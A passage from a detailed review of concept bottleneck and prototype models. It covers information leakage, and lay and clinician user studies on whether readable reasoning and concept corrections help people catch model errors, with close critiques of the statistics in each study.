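where r is an unnamed quantity that the model computes from the image. On images from the hospital's usual camera, r stays between −1 and 1 and slightly improves the predictions. A new camera produces images for which r is −4. The model misses the streaks on a melanoma, and the dermatologist enters them. The log-odds rise only to −2, a risk of 0.12, so the lesion remains "benign" with every concept on the screen correct. She might suspect a fault because the answer fits the findings so badly, but the concept list gives no clue to its source.

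An independently trained CBM with one number per concept avoids the problem, since her entry replaces everything the predictor received about streaks, but it also loses whatever r added on familiar images. MixCEM, developed by Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, is designed to keep both advantages. It splits each concept's representation into a part for the concept and a leftover part from the image, and learns to use the leftover part only when the image resembles its training data. If it reduced r to zero for the new camera, the same correction would give log-odds of 2 and a risk of 0.88. This requires the model to detect that the image is unfamiliar. In their experiments, MixCEM was more accurate than strong alternatives on both familiar and unfamiliar images, with and without corrections.

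### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that will matter. A model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate, and people are unlikely to use it.

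The paper calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. First, the leftover information must cover what the image shows about the answer beyond the named concepts. Second, the part of the representation that a correction replaces must contain what each concept contributes to the answer. The streaks value of 0.62 in the invented example fails the second condition, because confirming the streaks ruins the diagnosis.

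To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for errors that remain after a program has set every concept to its true value. This teaches the predictor to respond to corrections while using the leftover information. The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The leaky model had those 22 values and 500 unnamed ones:

| | Leaky model with the penalty | Independently trained CBM |
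|---|---|---|
| Species right, before correction | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept quality (ROC-AUC; 50% is chance) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

After several corrections, the leaky model was more accurate than the ordinary CBM with all 22 concepts corrected. Its predictor also appeared to use the concepts similarly to the ordinary CBM's. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five values with the largest weights in each model, and on average the two lists shared 4.3 values. Lists from two ordinary CBMs trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. Without the penalty, the leaky model's list shared only 2.0 with the ordinary CBM's.

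These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. The paper concedes that it sometimes does, and some leaky models trained without the penalty hardly responded to corrections when the list was incomplete. The paper also concedes that leakage can seriously weaken corrections on unfamiliar images and may help a model exploit misleading patterns. Espinosa Zarlenga regards such patterns as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to answer the objection about them. For a hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere, reliance on misleading patterns is one of the main risks, whether or not leakage causes it.

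The evidence on interpretability is weaker. The 500 unnamed values may still matter a lot even though the models share their five largest weights, because many small contributions can add up to a large one. The accuracies imply that the leaky model was right on at least 26% of the photographs where the ordinary CBM was wrong. An expert who read the 22 concepts on those photographs might find every one correct and still not know why the model chose the species it did.

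Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage is less accurate and explains no more. This is persuasive when the model decides alone or the expert only supplies corrections, but less so when the expert combines the model's answer with her own judgement, because she then needs to know what the answer already includes. For example, the knee model's list of concepts omits cysts, so a radiologist who sees a cyst may reasonably assume that the model ignored it and raise the grade. If the model had detected the cyst through leakage, her adjustment would count it twice. With a strict bottleneck, her adjustment would be sound, even though the model's own grade would be less accurate.

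A model with a side-channel can keep the extra accuracy without hiding where it comes from. Havasi and colleagues' model can compute its answer from the named concepts alone or with the unnamed values added, so a screen could show both answers. If they differed, the radiologist would know that something outside her list had changed the grade, and could look at the X-ray again before accepting it.

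## Experiments with lay users

Technical tests can show that a concept value is wrong, but not whether a person looking at the screen would notice. Experiments with members of the public test this by showing each group a different display of the same model. The results vary with the task. Seeing a model's workings made people worse at catching its large errors in apartment prices, while seeing a model's concepts seems to have made them better at catching errors about fraudulent emails. With photographs of birds, most of the benefit came in cases where the model was already right.

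### Apartment prices and a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as floor area and distance from the subway, and the same predicted price. Only the presentation of the model varied, so any difference between the groups' estimates had to come from the display. The model used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden.

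In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on 10 apartments, learning the real price of each. For each of 12 new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high because a linear model adds the same amount for every bathroom. If that amount were $300,000, for example, the model would add $300,000 for the third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment, which few buyers would pay.

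People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's output, so the formula helped them understand the model. But they followed its predictions no more closely than the other groups did, even though the model was more accurate than they were and following it would have improved their estimates. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see the weights corrected its predictions less than people who could not.

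Before the experiment, the researchers thought that seeing the weights might help people understand the model, which could make them either better at catching its mistakes on these apartments or more willing to follow it. Greater willingness doesn't fit the results well, because people who saw the weights did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments. The researchers suggest information overload instead, because people who are busy with a formula may overlook that the apartment is odd.

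A repeat with prices scaled down to typical American levels gave much the same results. The next experiment asked people for an estimate before they saw the model, which allowed the researchers to measure the weight of advice. Its usual formula is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (model's prediction − first estimate),

so it is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its prediction. It hardly differed between the visible two-fact model and the hidden eight-fact model. But people who saw the weights now corrected the unusual apartments better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked at the apartment before the formula appeared.

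In the last experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out when an apartment was unusual. For them, the disadvantage of seeing the model's weights almost disappeared. This is consistent with people having overlooked the oddities without the note, although the note could also have made participants more suspicious of the model's price estimates.

The amount of visible detail probably matters too. In an unplanned analysis, people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's output and made the least accurate estimates of their own. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect when they asked 1,000 people to calculate a model's output by hand, and then to calculate how it would change if the input changed slightly. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. A CBM's software does the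 second calculation for the user, who only has to judge whether the concept is right.

The apartment display also differs from a CBM's in that its facts about each apartment were correct and the fault was in the formula. A CBM's display includes claims about the case, such as "striped chest: present", that may be false and that a person can check by looking. The apartment experiments are therefore better evidence about the effects of crowded screens than about the effects of showing concepts.

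### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues tested CBMs with 705 people from the UK. Of these, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items with one of four levels of support: no help, the model's answer, the answer with six concepts, or the answer with six concepts that the person could change.

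The email concepts included "time pressure", which counts towards fraud, and "operational tone", which counts towards a legitimate message. The bird concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat". Clicking on a concept reversed it and updated the answer. A click might change the concept's value in the model from −0.5 to +1, and a second click would restore −0.5. A participant who agreed with a weakly detected concept therefore could not confirm it.

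The model was right on eight of each person's ten items and wrong on two. The instructions warned that it could make mistakes, and the most accurate participants received a small bonus. Nobody learned during the task whether an answer was right. The table shows the share of correct final decisions.

| | No help | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Answer and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
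| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

In the email study, all three kinds of help raised accuracy significantly, but their effects did not differ significantly from one another. In the bird study, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but they did not do significantly better than the group that saw only the answer. Neither study shows that, across all its participants, concepts improve decisions more than the answer alone does.

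The groups that saw concepts also scored slightly above the model's own 80%, which would count as complementary performance if the difference is real. But that 80% resulted from how the items were chosen. On the full test set, the email model was right 92.3% of the time. If people had responded to such a model's right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment, both the answer-only group and the group with fixed concepts would have been right about 85% of the time, less often than someone who accepted every answer. Difficult emails were over-represented in the experiment, so people would probably do better than 85% on ordinary ones, but they would have to exceed 92.3% to improve on the model alone.

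### When the model's answer was wrong

When the model misclassified an email, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time. People who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, about as often as people who had no help. The concepts seem to have kept people from being misled by the model's wrong answers without making them better at classifying emails.

This result is fragile. Its corrected p-value was 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. People with editable concepts saw the same six boxes, but their advantage over the answer-only group was not significant. Being able to click on a concept should not make it less informative, so part of the 13-point difference may be due to chance.

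The birds gave a different pattern:

| Birds | No help | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Answer and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Model wrong | about 69% | about 55% | about 50% | 60% |

The approximate figures are derived from the overall accuracies and could be off by several points. When given wrong answers, every supported group seems to have been less accurate than people who had no help, although none of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Fixed concepts gave no visible protection against this and seem mainly to have led people to accept correct answers.

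In an exploratory analysis of the bird data, people with fixed concepts were also less likely to follow a correct answer the more concepts were wrong. People with editable concepts showed no such decline. The two trends differed (p = 0.042), but neither was clear on its own. One possible reason is that people who can correct a mistaken "white throat" can see that the predicted species stays the same, while those who can't must guess whether the mistake matters.

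### How often people made corrections

People with editable concepts changed wrong ones more often than right ones, but they left most of the wrong ones alone.

| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| People who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |
| Accuracy on items with a change | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on items without a change | 83% | 79% |

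A third of participants never made a change. The others corrected only about half of the wrong bird concepts and a third of the wrong email concepts, though they had only six concepts to check. A simulation in which a program corrects every concept therefore assumes far more corrections than these participants made.

Some of the email "errors" may have been reasonable readings. A participant who left "operational tone" unchanged, for example, may have agreed with the model. Language models produced the concept labels in the email dataset. When two of the researchers independently labelled the items used in the experiments, they agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts.

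Changing a concept was associated with better decisions about birds but not about emails. Bogani and colleagues attribute this difference to the tasks. People are used to judging emails and need less help with them, and whether a message has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion. Few people can tell two species of sparrow apart, but most can see whether a bird's chest has stripes.

Their supplementary results suggest another reason, which is that even perfect corrections could hardly have improved the email model. Setting every concept to its recorded value raises the email model's test accuracy only from 92.3% to 93%, but raises the bird model's from 81.4% to 100%. Because the two experiments also differed in familiarity and in the clarity of the concepts, they cannot show which of these differences mattered.

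The bird task also suited corrections unusually well. As in the simulations with this dataset, a complete set of recorded values identifies the species. The researchers kept only photographs that showed all the relevant parts of the bird, and they checked the labels by hand. Outside the experiment, a person will often see a bird from behind and cannot describe its chest.

### Does editing help, or do careful people edit?

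When Bogani and colleagues excluded the 30 of 86 participants in the bird task who never changed a concept, accuracy in the editable group rose from 83% to 86%. The higher figure was significantly above the answer-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). They conclude that active interaction is important for getting the full benefit of a concept bottleneck model (CBM).

The comparison is unfair because people who edit may be more careful than average, while the answer-only group includes people who would not have edited. The overall figures imply that the excluded participants were right about 77% of the time. They may have done worse because they did not edit, or because they were paying less attention overall.

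The researchers recognise this problem but argue that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement in the email study. The supplementary tables weaken that argument. They compare each group's odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with those of people who had no help. Excluding the non-editors raised this ratio from 1.98 to 2.69 for birds and from 1.65 to 2.04 for emails. The increase for emails is smaller but not negligible, and participants were no more accurate on the emails they edited. That increase is most likely because better participants chose to edit, which could also explain part of the increase for birds.

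A fairer test compares everyone who had editable concepts with everyone who had fixed ones, whether or not they clicked on anything. On birds, the first group scored 83% and the second 82%. If the option to edit made no difference to the 35% who never used it, the other 65% gained an average of 1/0.65, or about 1.5 percentage points. With a difference that small, the true effect could easily be zero.

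Some better evidence that editing helped comes from an analysis that allowed for some people being better at the task and some photographs being easier. Among people who made changes, accuracy was still higher on the birds where they did so, which a general difference between careful and careless people can't explain. But someone who looks closely at a particular photograph may both notice the missing stripes and recognise the species, and would then have been right without making the edit. The small difference between the fixed and editable groups suggests that looking closely explains most of the higher accuracy.

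Uneven exclusions make the bird results harder to interpret. The researchers removed 209 of the 551 people they had recruited, 196 of them for failing an attention check. Of those 196, 130 were in the no-help group and nine were in the group with editable concepts. If failing a check is a sign of carelessness, the people left in the no-help group were unusually careful, and the table understates the benefit of help. But the researchers suspect that many of those excluded had merely overlooked instructions in a part of the screen they had no other reason to read.

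The questionnaires provide little evidence that readable reasoning made people trust the model more. Average trust did not differ significantly between people who saw only the answer and people who saw concepts. Those who had edited concepts agreed less than the answer-only group with one of the eight statements, that the system could do the task better than a novice. This fits the idea that finding wrong concepts lowers people's opinion of a model, but the evidence comes from the same self-selected group.

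### Blackjack with a better and a worse model

Alongside their study of dermatologists, Furby and colleagues asked 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play 15 games of blackjack. From the second game on, a CBM read the cards, predicted concepts such as the player's total and the dealer's first card, and recommended a move. A move counted as correct if it matched a published strategy guide, whether or not the player won.

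The researchers trained the worse of the two models on cards whose aces and sevens had an unusual design, then used it with an ordinary deck. It got 96.4% of concepts and 81.3% of moves right, compared with 99.8% and 98.9% for the better model. A later passage in the paper gives the two models' accuracy on moves as 99.8% and 96.4%, but those are the figures for concepts. The difference affects how to judge players' trust in the worse model, whose move they chose 74.6% of the time. That would be severe under-reliance if the model were right on 96.4% of moves, but it is much less surprising at 81.3%.

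Thirteen people used each combination of model and display:

| Display | Better model | Worse model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts with sliders, person never used them | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts with sliders, person used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders and heat maps, person never used the sliders | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Sliders and heat maps, person used the sliders | 83.4% | 86.6% |

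Players who saw concepts chose correct moves more often than players who saw only a recommendation (p = 0.042). This p-value comes from a one-sided test for improvement, and an ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.08, so the evidence is weak.

Two pairs of summary rows in the published results need correcting. The rows for all users of each model repeat the figures for the groups that saw only a recommendation. The separate groups' results put these figures at about 86% for the better model and between 80% and 83% for the worse one. The rows for people who did and did not use sliders also appear to be swapped. The scores of the 23 people who used sliders and the 81 who did not average to the stated 83.6% only if the slider users scored 84.7% and the others 83.3%. Furby and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups.

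People who used the sliders did better than people who had them and left them alone, but only with the worse model. This is plausible, since corrections are more useful when there is more to correct, but only 23 of the 52 people with sliders used them, so each of these subgroups was tiny and self-selected. Including everyone who had sliders, whether or not they used them, avoids the self-selection. With the better model, both slider groups then scored below the 91.0% scored by people who saw concepts without sliders. With the worse model, there was no consistent difference.

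People's use of the sliders is more informative. In the groups without heat maps, 47 of 73 changes to the worse model looked like error corrections, compared with 11 of 55 changes to the better one. As the games went on, people made fewer changes when the concepts were right but kept making about two per hand when some were wrong. They evidently noticed many of the errors.

Furby and colleagues treat agreement with the model as a sign of trust and warn that interventions can lead to over-trust. Players agreed with the model on 86.7% of the hands where they used sliders, compared with 77.1% of the others. But the 86.7% includes agreement with recommendations the model displayed after a player changed the sliders. Agreement with the model's original recommendation was almost the same, at 76.7% on hands with slider use and 77.1% on the others. A player who adjusts the sliders until the model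 recommends the move she already prefers will agree with it more often without trusting it any more.

### Where the sign of an error appears

In the apartment experiments, the sign that something was wrong was the apartment's odd combination of rooms, and the formula distracted people from it. Asking people for their own estimate first, or pointing out the odd combination, directed their attention to the apartment. In the bird and blackjack experiments, the display itself could show an error as a statement that contradicted the picture. People found many of these errors when the list of concepts was short and they could check each one at a glance.

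This account fits the emails less well, because the concepts were debatable and correcting them hardly improved the model. If the concepts did help there, it may have been by showing how weak the model's reasons were. Someone who learns that the model classified a message as legitimate because it looks like a routine update may realize that a fraudster could easily write one.

It also matters whether the person knows more about the concept than the model does. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier system that recommended documents and let people edit its description of their interests. The edits made its recommendations 20% to 47% more accurate, and most people could judge their own interests without help. In another experiment they describe, people labelling photographs could choose which parts of the image the model should examine. They were right 72.7% of the time, compared with 73.6%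 for people who received fixed predictions, and they often agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong.

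## Experiments with clinicians using interpretable-by-design models

Clinicians in these experiments usually made better decisions when they could see a model's prediction. It is much less certain that seeing the readable reasoning behind the prediction improved their decisions further. Their confidence tended to rise even when the gain in accuracy was small or doubtful. Clinicians could correct the model's concepts in only one experiment, which was on skin lesions.

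### Dermatologists with sliders

Furby and colleagues recruited 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs, five of melanoma and five of seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A CBM gave a second opinion based on 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". The model was right on 88.5% of its test images but on only seven of these ten. All 12 clinicians had a slider for each concept, and six also saw heat maps.

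Seven clinicians made 93 changes during 32 of the 120 diagnoses, and two of them made nearly 60 of those changes. Five other clinicians never moved a slider, so the share of non-editors was about as high as among the lay participants in the study by Bogani and colleagues. About half of the changes (48) looked like error corrections, and the rest looked like exploration.

All 48 corrections came from the group without heat maps, which made 82 changes in total, compared with 11 in the group with heat maps. Furby and colleagues suggest that clinicians had already learned enough about the model's behavior from the heat maps. But two people made most of the changes, so the gap may only reflect which group they happened to be in.

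The changes generally brought the concept values closer to the dataset's labels, or at least no further away. However, they did not reliably improve the model's diagnoses, and only 14 of the 93 altered the diagnosis. Correcting concepts helped much less here than in the knee and bird simulations, where programs made the corrections. Furby and colleagues think dermatologists and the model give weight to different concepts.

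The list of concepts may also have contributed to the problem. The dataset has 48 concepts, and the researchers kept only those that occurred at least 50 times. The remaining concepts describe skin conditions in general, so a dermatologist trying to tell a melanoma from a keratosis may have wanted to enter a sign that had no slider. The dermatologists also had only one photograph and no patient history, and could not examine the lesion more closely when unsure about a concept.

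### Agreement and over-trust

Furby and colleagues conclude that clinicians who made no changes trusted the model too much, while making changes helped clinicians match their trust to the model's real accuracy. They base this on two comparisons:

| | No changes | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model's original diagnosis | 81.8% (88 diagnoses) | 65.6% (32 diagnoses) |
| Correct diagnoses | 78.0% (5 people) | 78.6% (7 people) |

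The model was right on 70% of the images. Agreement of 81.8% is well above that figure, and 65.6% is close to it.

However, the agreement row groups the results by diagnosis and the accuracy row groups them by clinician. Of the 88 diagnoses made without changes, 38 came from clinicians who moved sliders on other images, so the 81.8% agreement rate does not describe a group of trusting clinicians who never intervened. The table also omits the accuracy of the 32 diagnoses in which a clinician made a change.

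A more basic problem is that people have most reason to intervene when they already disagree with the model. A dermatologist who thinks a lesion is a keratosis but reads the prediction "malignant" will want to know why, so she opens the list and moves a slider. If she had also thought the lesion malignant, she might have gone straight to the next image. Agreement would then be lower on images where someone moved a slider, even if the sliders never affected anyone's opinion.

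Comparing agreement with the model's accuracy does not reveal over-trust either, because the rate of agreement does not show whether people agree in the right cases. A clinician who never looks at the model's predictions could still agree with all of them if both misclassify the same three lesions and no others. Participants also reported giving the predictions little weight, which does not fit well with over-trust.

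The statistical evidence is also weaker than the published p-value of 0.03 suggests. That value comes from a one-sided test, as in the blackjack study, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Both tests also treat the 120 diagnoses as independent, although they came from 12 people looking at the same ten photographs.

Furby and colleagues also report that agreement rose from 65.6% to 78.1% after clinicians made changes. As in the blackjack study, the higher figure also counts matches with diagnoses that the model displayed after a change. Agreement with the last diagnosis the model displayed was 65.6%, the same as at the start.

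The published totals allow a rough estimate of how often clinicians were right when the model was wrong. Clinicians were right in 94 diagnoses and the model in 84, and they disagreed in 27. These totals imply that the clinician was right in about 18 of the disagreements and the model in about eight. The totals do not fit together exactly if only two answers were possible, so these estimates could be slightly off. On these estimates, clinicians gave the correct diagnosis about 90% of the time when the model was right and about half the time when it was wrong.

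This apparently large effect of bad advice rests on only three photographs, which may have been hard for everyone. The clinicians recognised 88% of the melanomas and 68% of the keratoses, so they leaned towards suspecting cancer. If the model's mistakes were keratoses that it called malignant, the clinicians might have made the same mistakes without it. The experiment had no group that diagnosed the photographs unaided, so this possibility can't be ruled out.

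### Estimating the age of a fetus

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They worked first unaided, then with a model's prediction, and then with the prediction and an explanation, with at least 24 hours between stages.

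The part-prototype model assigns each scan to one of 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide. Its 65 prototypes were too many to look at, so its designers simplified it by removing the weak connections. The four prototypes shown to clinicians then accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, compared with 42% without this step.

| | Average error, in days |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 |
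| With the prediction | 15.7 |
| With the prediction and prototypes | 14.3 |
| Model alone | 9.4 |

The prediction clearly helped (p = 0.008). The further improvement with prototypes was not significant (p = 0.6), though that test treated the same ten clinicians as different people in each stage. Nicolson and colleagues also list how much each clinician's error changed, which allows a paired comparison. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the prototypes could have helped a good deal or done slight harm.

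Some of the 1.4-day difference could also come from practice, because everyone saw the prototypes last, after doing the task twice. A second group that repeated the task with only the prediction would have shown how much.

The task was also unusual for the sonographers, who normally date a pregnancy by taking measurements such as head circumference and looking them up on a growth chart. They are not trained to judge gestational age by eye. They were the most qualified people available, but the prediction helped them so much partly because anyone does this task badly unaided. A radiologist who reads knee images every week would probably benefit less from a prediction.

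Individual clinicians reacted very differently to the prototypes. Six made smaller errors with them and four made larger ones, although several of these changes were under two days. One clinician's estimates fell within the model's age range 49% of the time before the prototypes were shown and 98% of the time afterwards, and this clinician's average error dropped by 7.1 days. For another clinician, the share of estimates within the range fell from 97% to 69%, and the average error rose by 4.4 days. This person wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at the predictions.

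Clinicians who said the explanations had helped tended to be those who improved (r = −0.74). Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age, experience or opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit. With only ten participants, the study could have missed all but a very strong predictor. But a hospital could not use these results to decide which clinicians should see the prototypes.

Some complaints concern the prototypes themselves. One clinician found that the boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the forehead, while the fetus in the new scan lay in a different position. Another could not understand why prototypes from completely different stages of pregnancy had contributed. Both clinicians were checking the model's reasoning, as a readable model encourages people to do. They thought the comparisons were poor, but the model was far more accurate than they were.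 Someone who judges this model by whether its reasoning looks sensible will sometimes reject good advice.

The prototypes did not increase trust. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though neither change was significant. Clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose from 3.18 when they worked alone to 3.33 with the prediction and 3.39 with the prototypes. Both increases were significant but tiny, and Nicolson and colleagues point out that some clinicians may just have felt surer the third time they made an estimate.

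### Scoring reliance on a numerical estimate

Common measures of over-reliance apply only when a model's output is either right or wrong. An estimate of age is nearly always somewhat wrong, so Nicolson and colleagues compare the model with the clinician. Let a be the clinician's estimate without help, a′ the clinician's estimate after seeing the model's, m the model's estimate and y the true age.

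- She relied on the model if she moved closer to it: |a′ − m| < |a − m|.
- The model was better if it was closer to the truth than she had been: |m − y| < |a − y|.

The clinician under-relied if the model was better and she did not move closer to it, and over-relied if she moved closer to a model that was no better. Otherwise, her reliance was appropriate.

These invented examples, for a fetus of 30 weeks, show how the rule works:

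| Own estimate | Model | Final estimate | Final error | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 31 | 30 | 0 | Appropriate |
| 26 | 31 | 26 | 4 | Under-reliance |
| 30 | 33 | 32 | 2 | Over-reliance |
| 26 | 31 | 26.5 | 3.5 | Appropriate |
| 29 | 32 | 30 | 0 | Over-reliance |

The rule avoids an arbitrary cut-off for a "correct" estimate and takes account of how good the clinician is. But it records only the direction in which she moved. In the fourth example she almost ignores much better advice, and this counts as appropriate. In the last example she and the model err on opposite sides of the truth and she sensibly settles in between, but her perfect answer is classed as over-reliance. Nicolson and colleagues say they are judging whether the behaviour was justified, not whether the estimate improved. The measure still depends on y, which the clinician does not know, so Fok and Weld's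 objection to scoring reliance by outcome applies here too.

By this measure, 65.8% of estimates showed appropriate reliance with the prediction alone and 69.2% with prototypes, which is not a significant difference. Under-reliance was about 1.8 times as common as over-reliance before clinicians saw the prototypes and 1.9 times as common afterwards. Only the second difference was significant, because clinicians varied less after seeing the prototypes, so it does not show that prototypes made them more sceptical.

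The ratio also does not show that clinicians were generally too reluctant to follow the model. They could over-rely only on images where their own first estimate was at least as good as the model's, and the average errors suggest that there were fewer of those. With prototypes, roughly 20% of estimates showed under-reliance and 10% over-reliance. If the model was closer to the truth on, for example, 75% of images, clinicians failed to move towards better advice in 20 of every 75 cases (27%) and moved towards advice that was no better in 10 of every 25 (40%). They would then have been worse at resisting advice that was no better than their own estimate than at accepting better advice.

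### Prototypes for breast ultrasound

Prototypes may work better in a task that clinicians already do by comparing images. Radiologists often judge a breast lump partly by its resemblance to lumps they have seen before. *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents MUP-Net, a part-prototype model built for this task. Its inputs are three kinds of ultrasound image of the same lump: an ordinary one, one that shows blood flow and one that shows stiffness.

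The developers restricted which training cases could serve as prototypes. For the ordinary and blood-flow images, a benign prototype had to come from a benign lump that had looked fairly harmless, and a malignant one from a cancer that had looked highly suspicious. Excluding borderline cases should spare radiologists some of the baffling comparisons in the fetal study, but it also makes the prototypes textbook cases, unlike the lumps on which radiologists most need help.

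Nine radiologists assessed 120 lumps, half of them cancers. They first worked alone, then could change their answers after seeing the model's risk estimate, six prototypes and a score for how much each prototype had contributed. Their average accuracy in calling a lump benign or malignant rose from 73.7% to 78.7%.

| Radiologist's experience | Alone | With MUP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| 18 years | 85.0% | 85.0% |
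| 13 years | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| 10 years | 73.3% | 80.8% |
| 5 years | 75.0% | 80.8% |
| 3 years | 79.1% | 82.5% |
| 3 years | 70.0% | 75.8% |
| 2 years | 70.8% | 77.5% |
| 1 year | 63.3% | 75.8% |
| 1 year | 62.5% | 65.8% |

All but the two most experienced radiologists improved by this measure. The gains seem to depend on room for improvement as well as experience, since the radiologist with ten years of experience started at only 73.3%.

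The model would probably have done better alone than most of the radiologists did with its help. Among all 288 lumps in its test set, it recognised 75.2% of the cancers and 91.8% of the benign lumps. On an equal mix of the two, it would be right about 83.5% of the time. Only the two most experienced radiologists exceeded that figure with the model's help, and both had already exceeded it without help.

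Effects on patients were smaller than the article's text suggests. Yan and colleagues write that seven of the nine radiologists would have sent fewer benign lumps for biopsy and that eight would have sent more cancers. Their figures for each radiologist show that six would have sent fewer benign lumps and three would have sent more cancers, while one would have sent one fewer cancer. Both averages improved, with the share of benign lumps sent for biopsy falling from 55% to 50% and the share of cancers rising from 92% to 94%.

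Everyone worked alone first and could revise their answers only afterward, so some of the benefit may come from looking twice. Yan and colleagues partly address this with an additional test in which radiologists saw the model's risk estimate without prototypes. They report better assessments with the prototypes. Unlike the fetal results, this suggests that comparisons with earlier cases can help more than a prediction alone.

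Yan and colleagues' evidence on the model's mistakes comes from a questionnaire. For each lump, radiologists said whether they accepted the risk estimate, whether the prototypes resembled the lump and whether the contribution scores made sense. When the model was wrong, most rejected the estimate and the scores but still accepted the prototypes. Yan and colleagues see this as a sign that prototypes can help radiologists stand by a correct decision.

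The answers could also mean that the prototypes did not help radiologists recognize the model's errors. Individual radiologists accepted the prototypes for 77% to 97% of the 120 lumps, so the prototypes may have looked convincing whether the model was right or wrong. In that case, something else, perhaps the lump itself, must have led radiologists to reject the wrong estimates. A questionnaire also cannot show whether they then gave the right answer, which is what matters for the patient.

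What people said about the model also poorly predicted how it affected them. The radiologist with 13 years' experience accepted the risk estimate on 98% of lumps and the one with 18 years' experience accepted it on 11%, but neither became more or less accurate.

### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

With a prototype, the radiologist has to work out why two images are alike. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tried to avoid this problem with a system that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms. They mention an earlier large study in which participants mostly ignored the explanations.

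Their system gives explanations "alongside" its diagnoses, which would describe a CBM and a network that predicts the features and the diagnosis separately equally well. The experiment is therefore evidence about how dermatologists respond to explanations in familiar terms, but not about the value of a bottleneck or of corrections.

Chanda and colleagues set out to measure clinicians' accuracy, confidence and trust in a three-phase study. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* reports that 116 clinicians took part. Chanda and colleagues report that confidence and trust were significantly higher with the system that explained its output than with an AI system that gave no explanations. They do not claim a similar gain in accuracy in their summary. They also found that the system's explanations closely matched those that dermatologists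 gave, which may be one reason trust rose, judging by the intensive-care interviews.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a later experiment, did find an improvement in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and ordinary moles while a device tracked their eyes. Explanations raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on moles, by 2.8 percentage points over AI without explanations. If the images were evenly divided between melanomas and moles, that is one more correct diagnosis for roughly every two dermatologists.

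Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists' gaze paused more often on complex lesions and in cases where they disagreed with the system, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. Disagreement seems to have prompted a closer look. When a dermatologist and the system make the same mistake, there would be no disagreement to prompt one, although oversight most needs to catch these shared errors.

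### Risk curves for kidney patients and pregnancies

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare, which plots how a patient's risk changes from visit to visit and lists the measurements that mattered most. It predicts death within a year for kidney patients on dialysis and premature birth for women expecting more than one baby. A language model adds a written summary.

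The model that Zhu and colleagues call interpretable only partly fits the definition of interpretable by design. A neural network reads the visits in sequence and computes an importance score for each measurement as part of making its prediction, so the scores are closer to the real computation than a separate explanation would be. But nobody can follow how the network turns the visits into a risk. Clinicians also could not change a value to see the effect, though the researchers plan to add that option.

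Sixteen doctors, nurses and trainees each assessed five patients with AICare and five from an ordinary summary of the records. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included patients for whom the model was wrong. They report accuracy for eight participants, all from the kidney department of one hospital:

| | Without AICare | With AICare |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Five senior clinicians | 56.0% | 80.0% |
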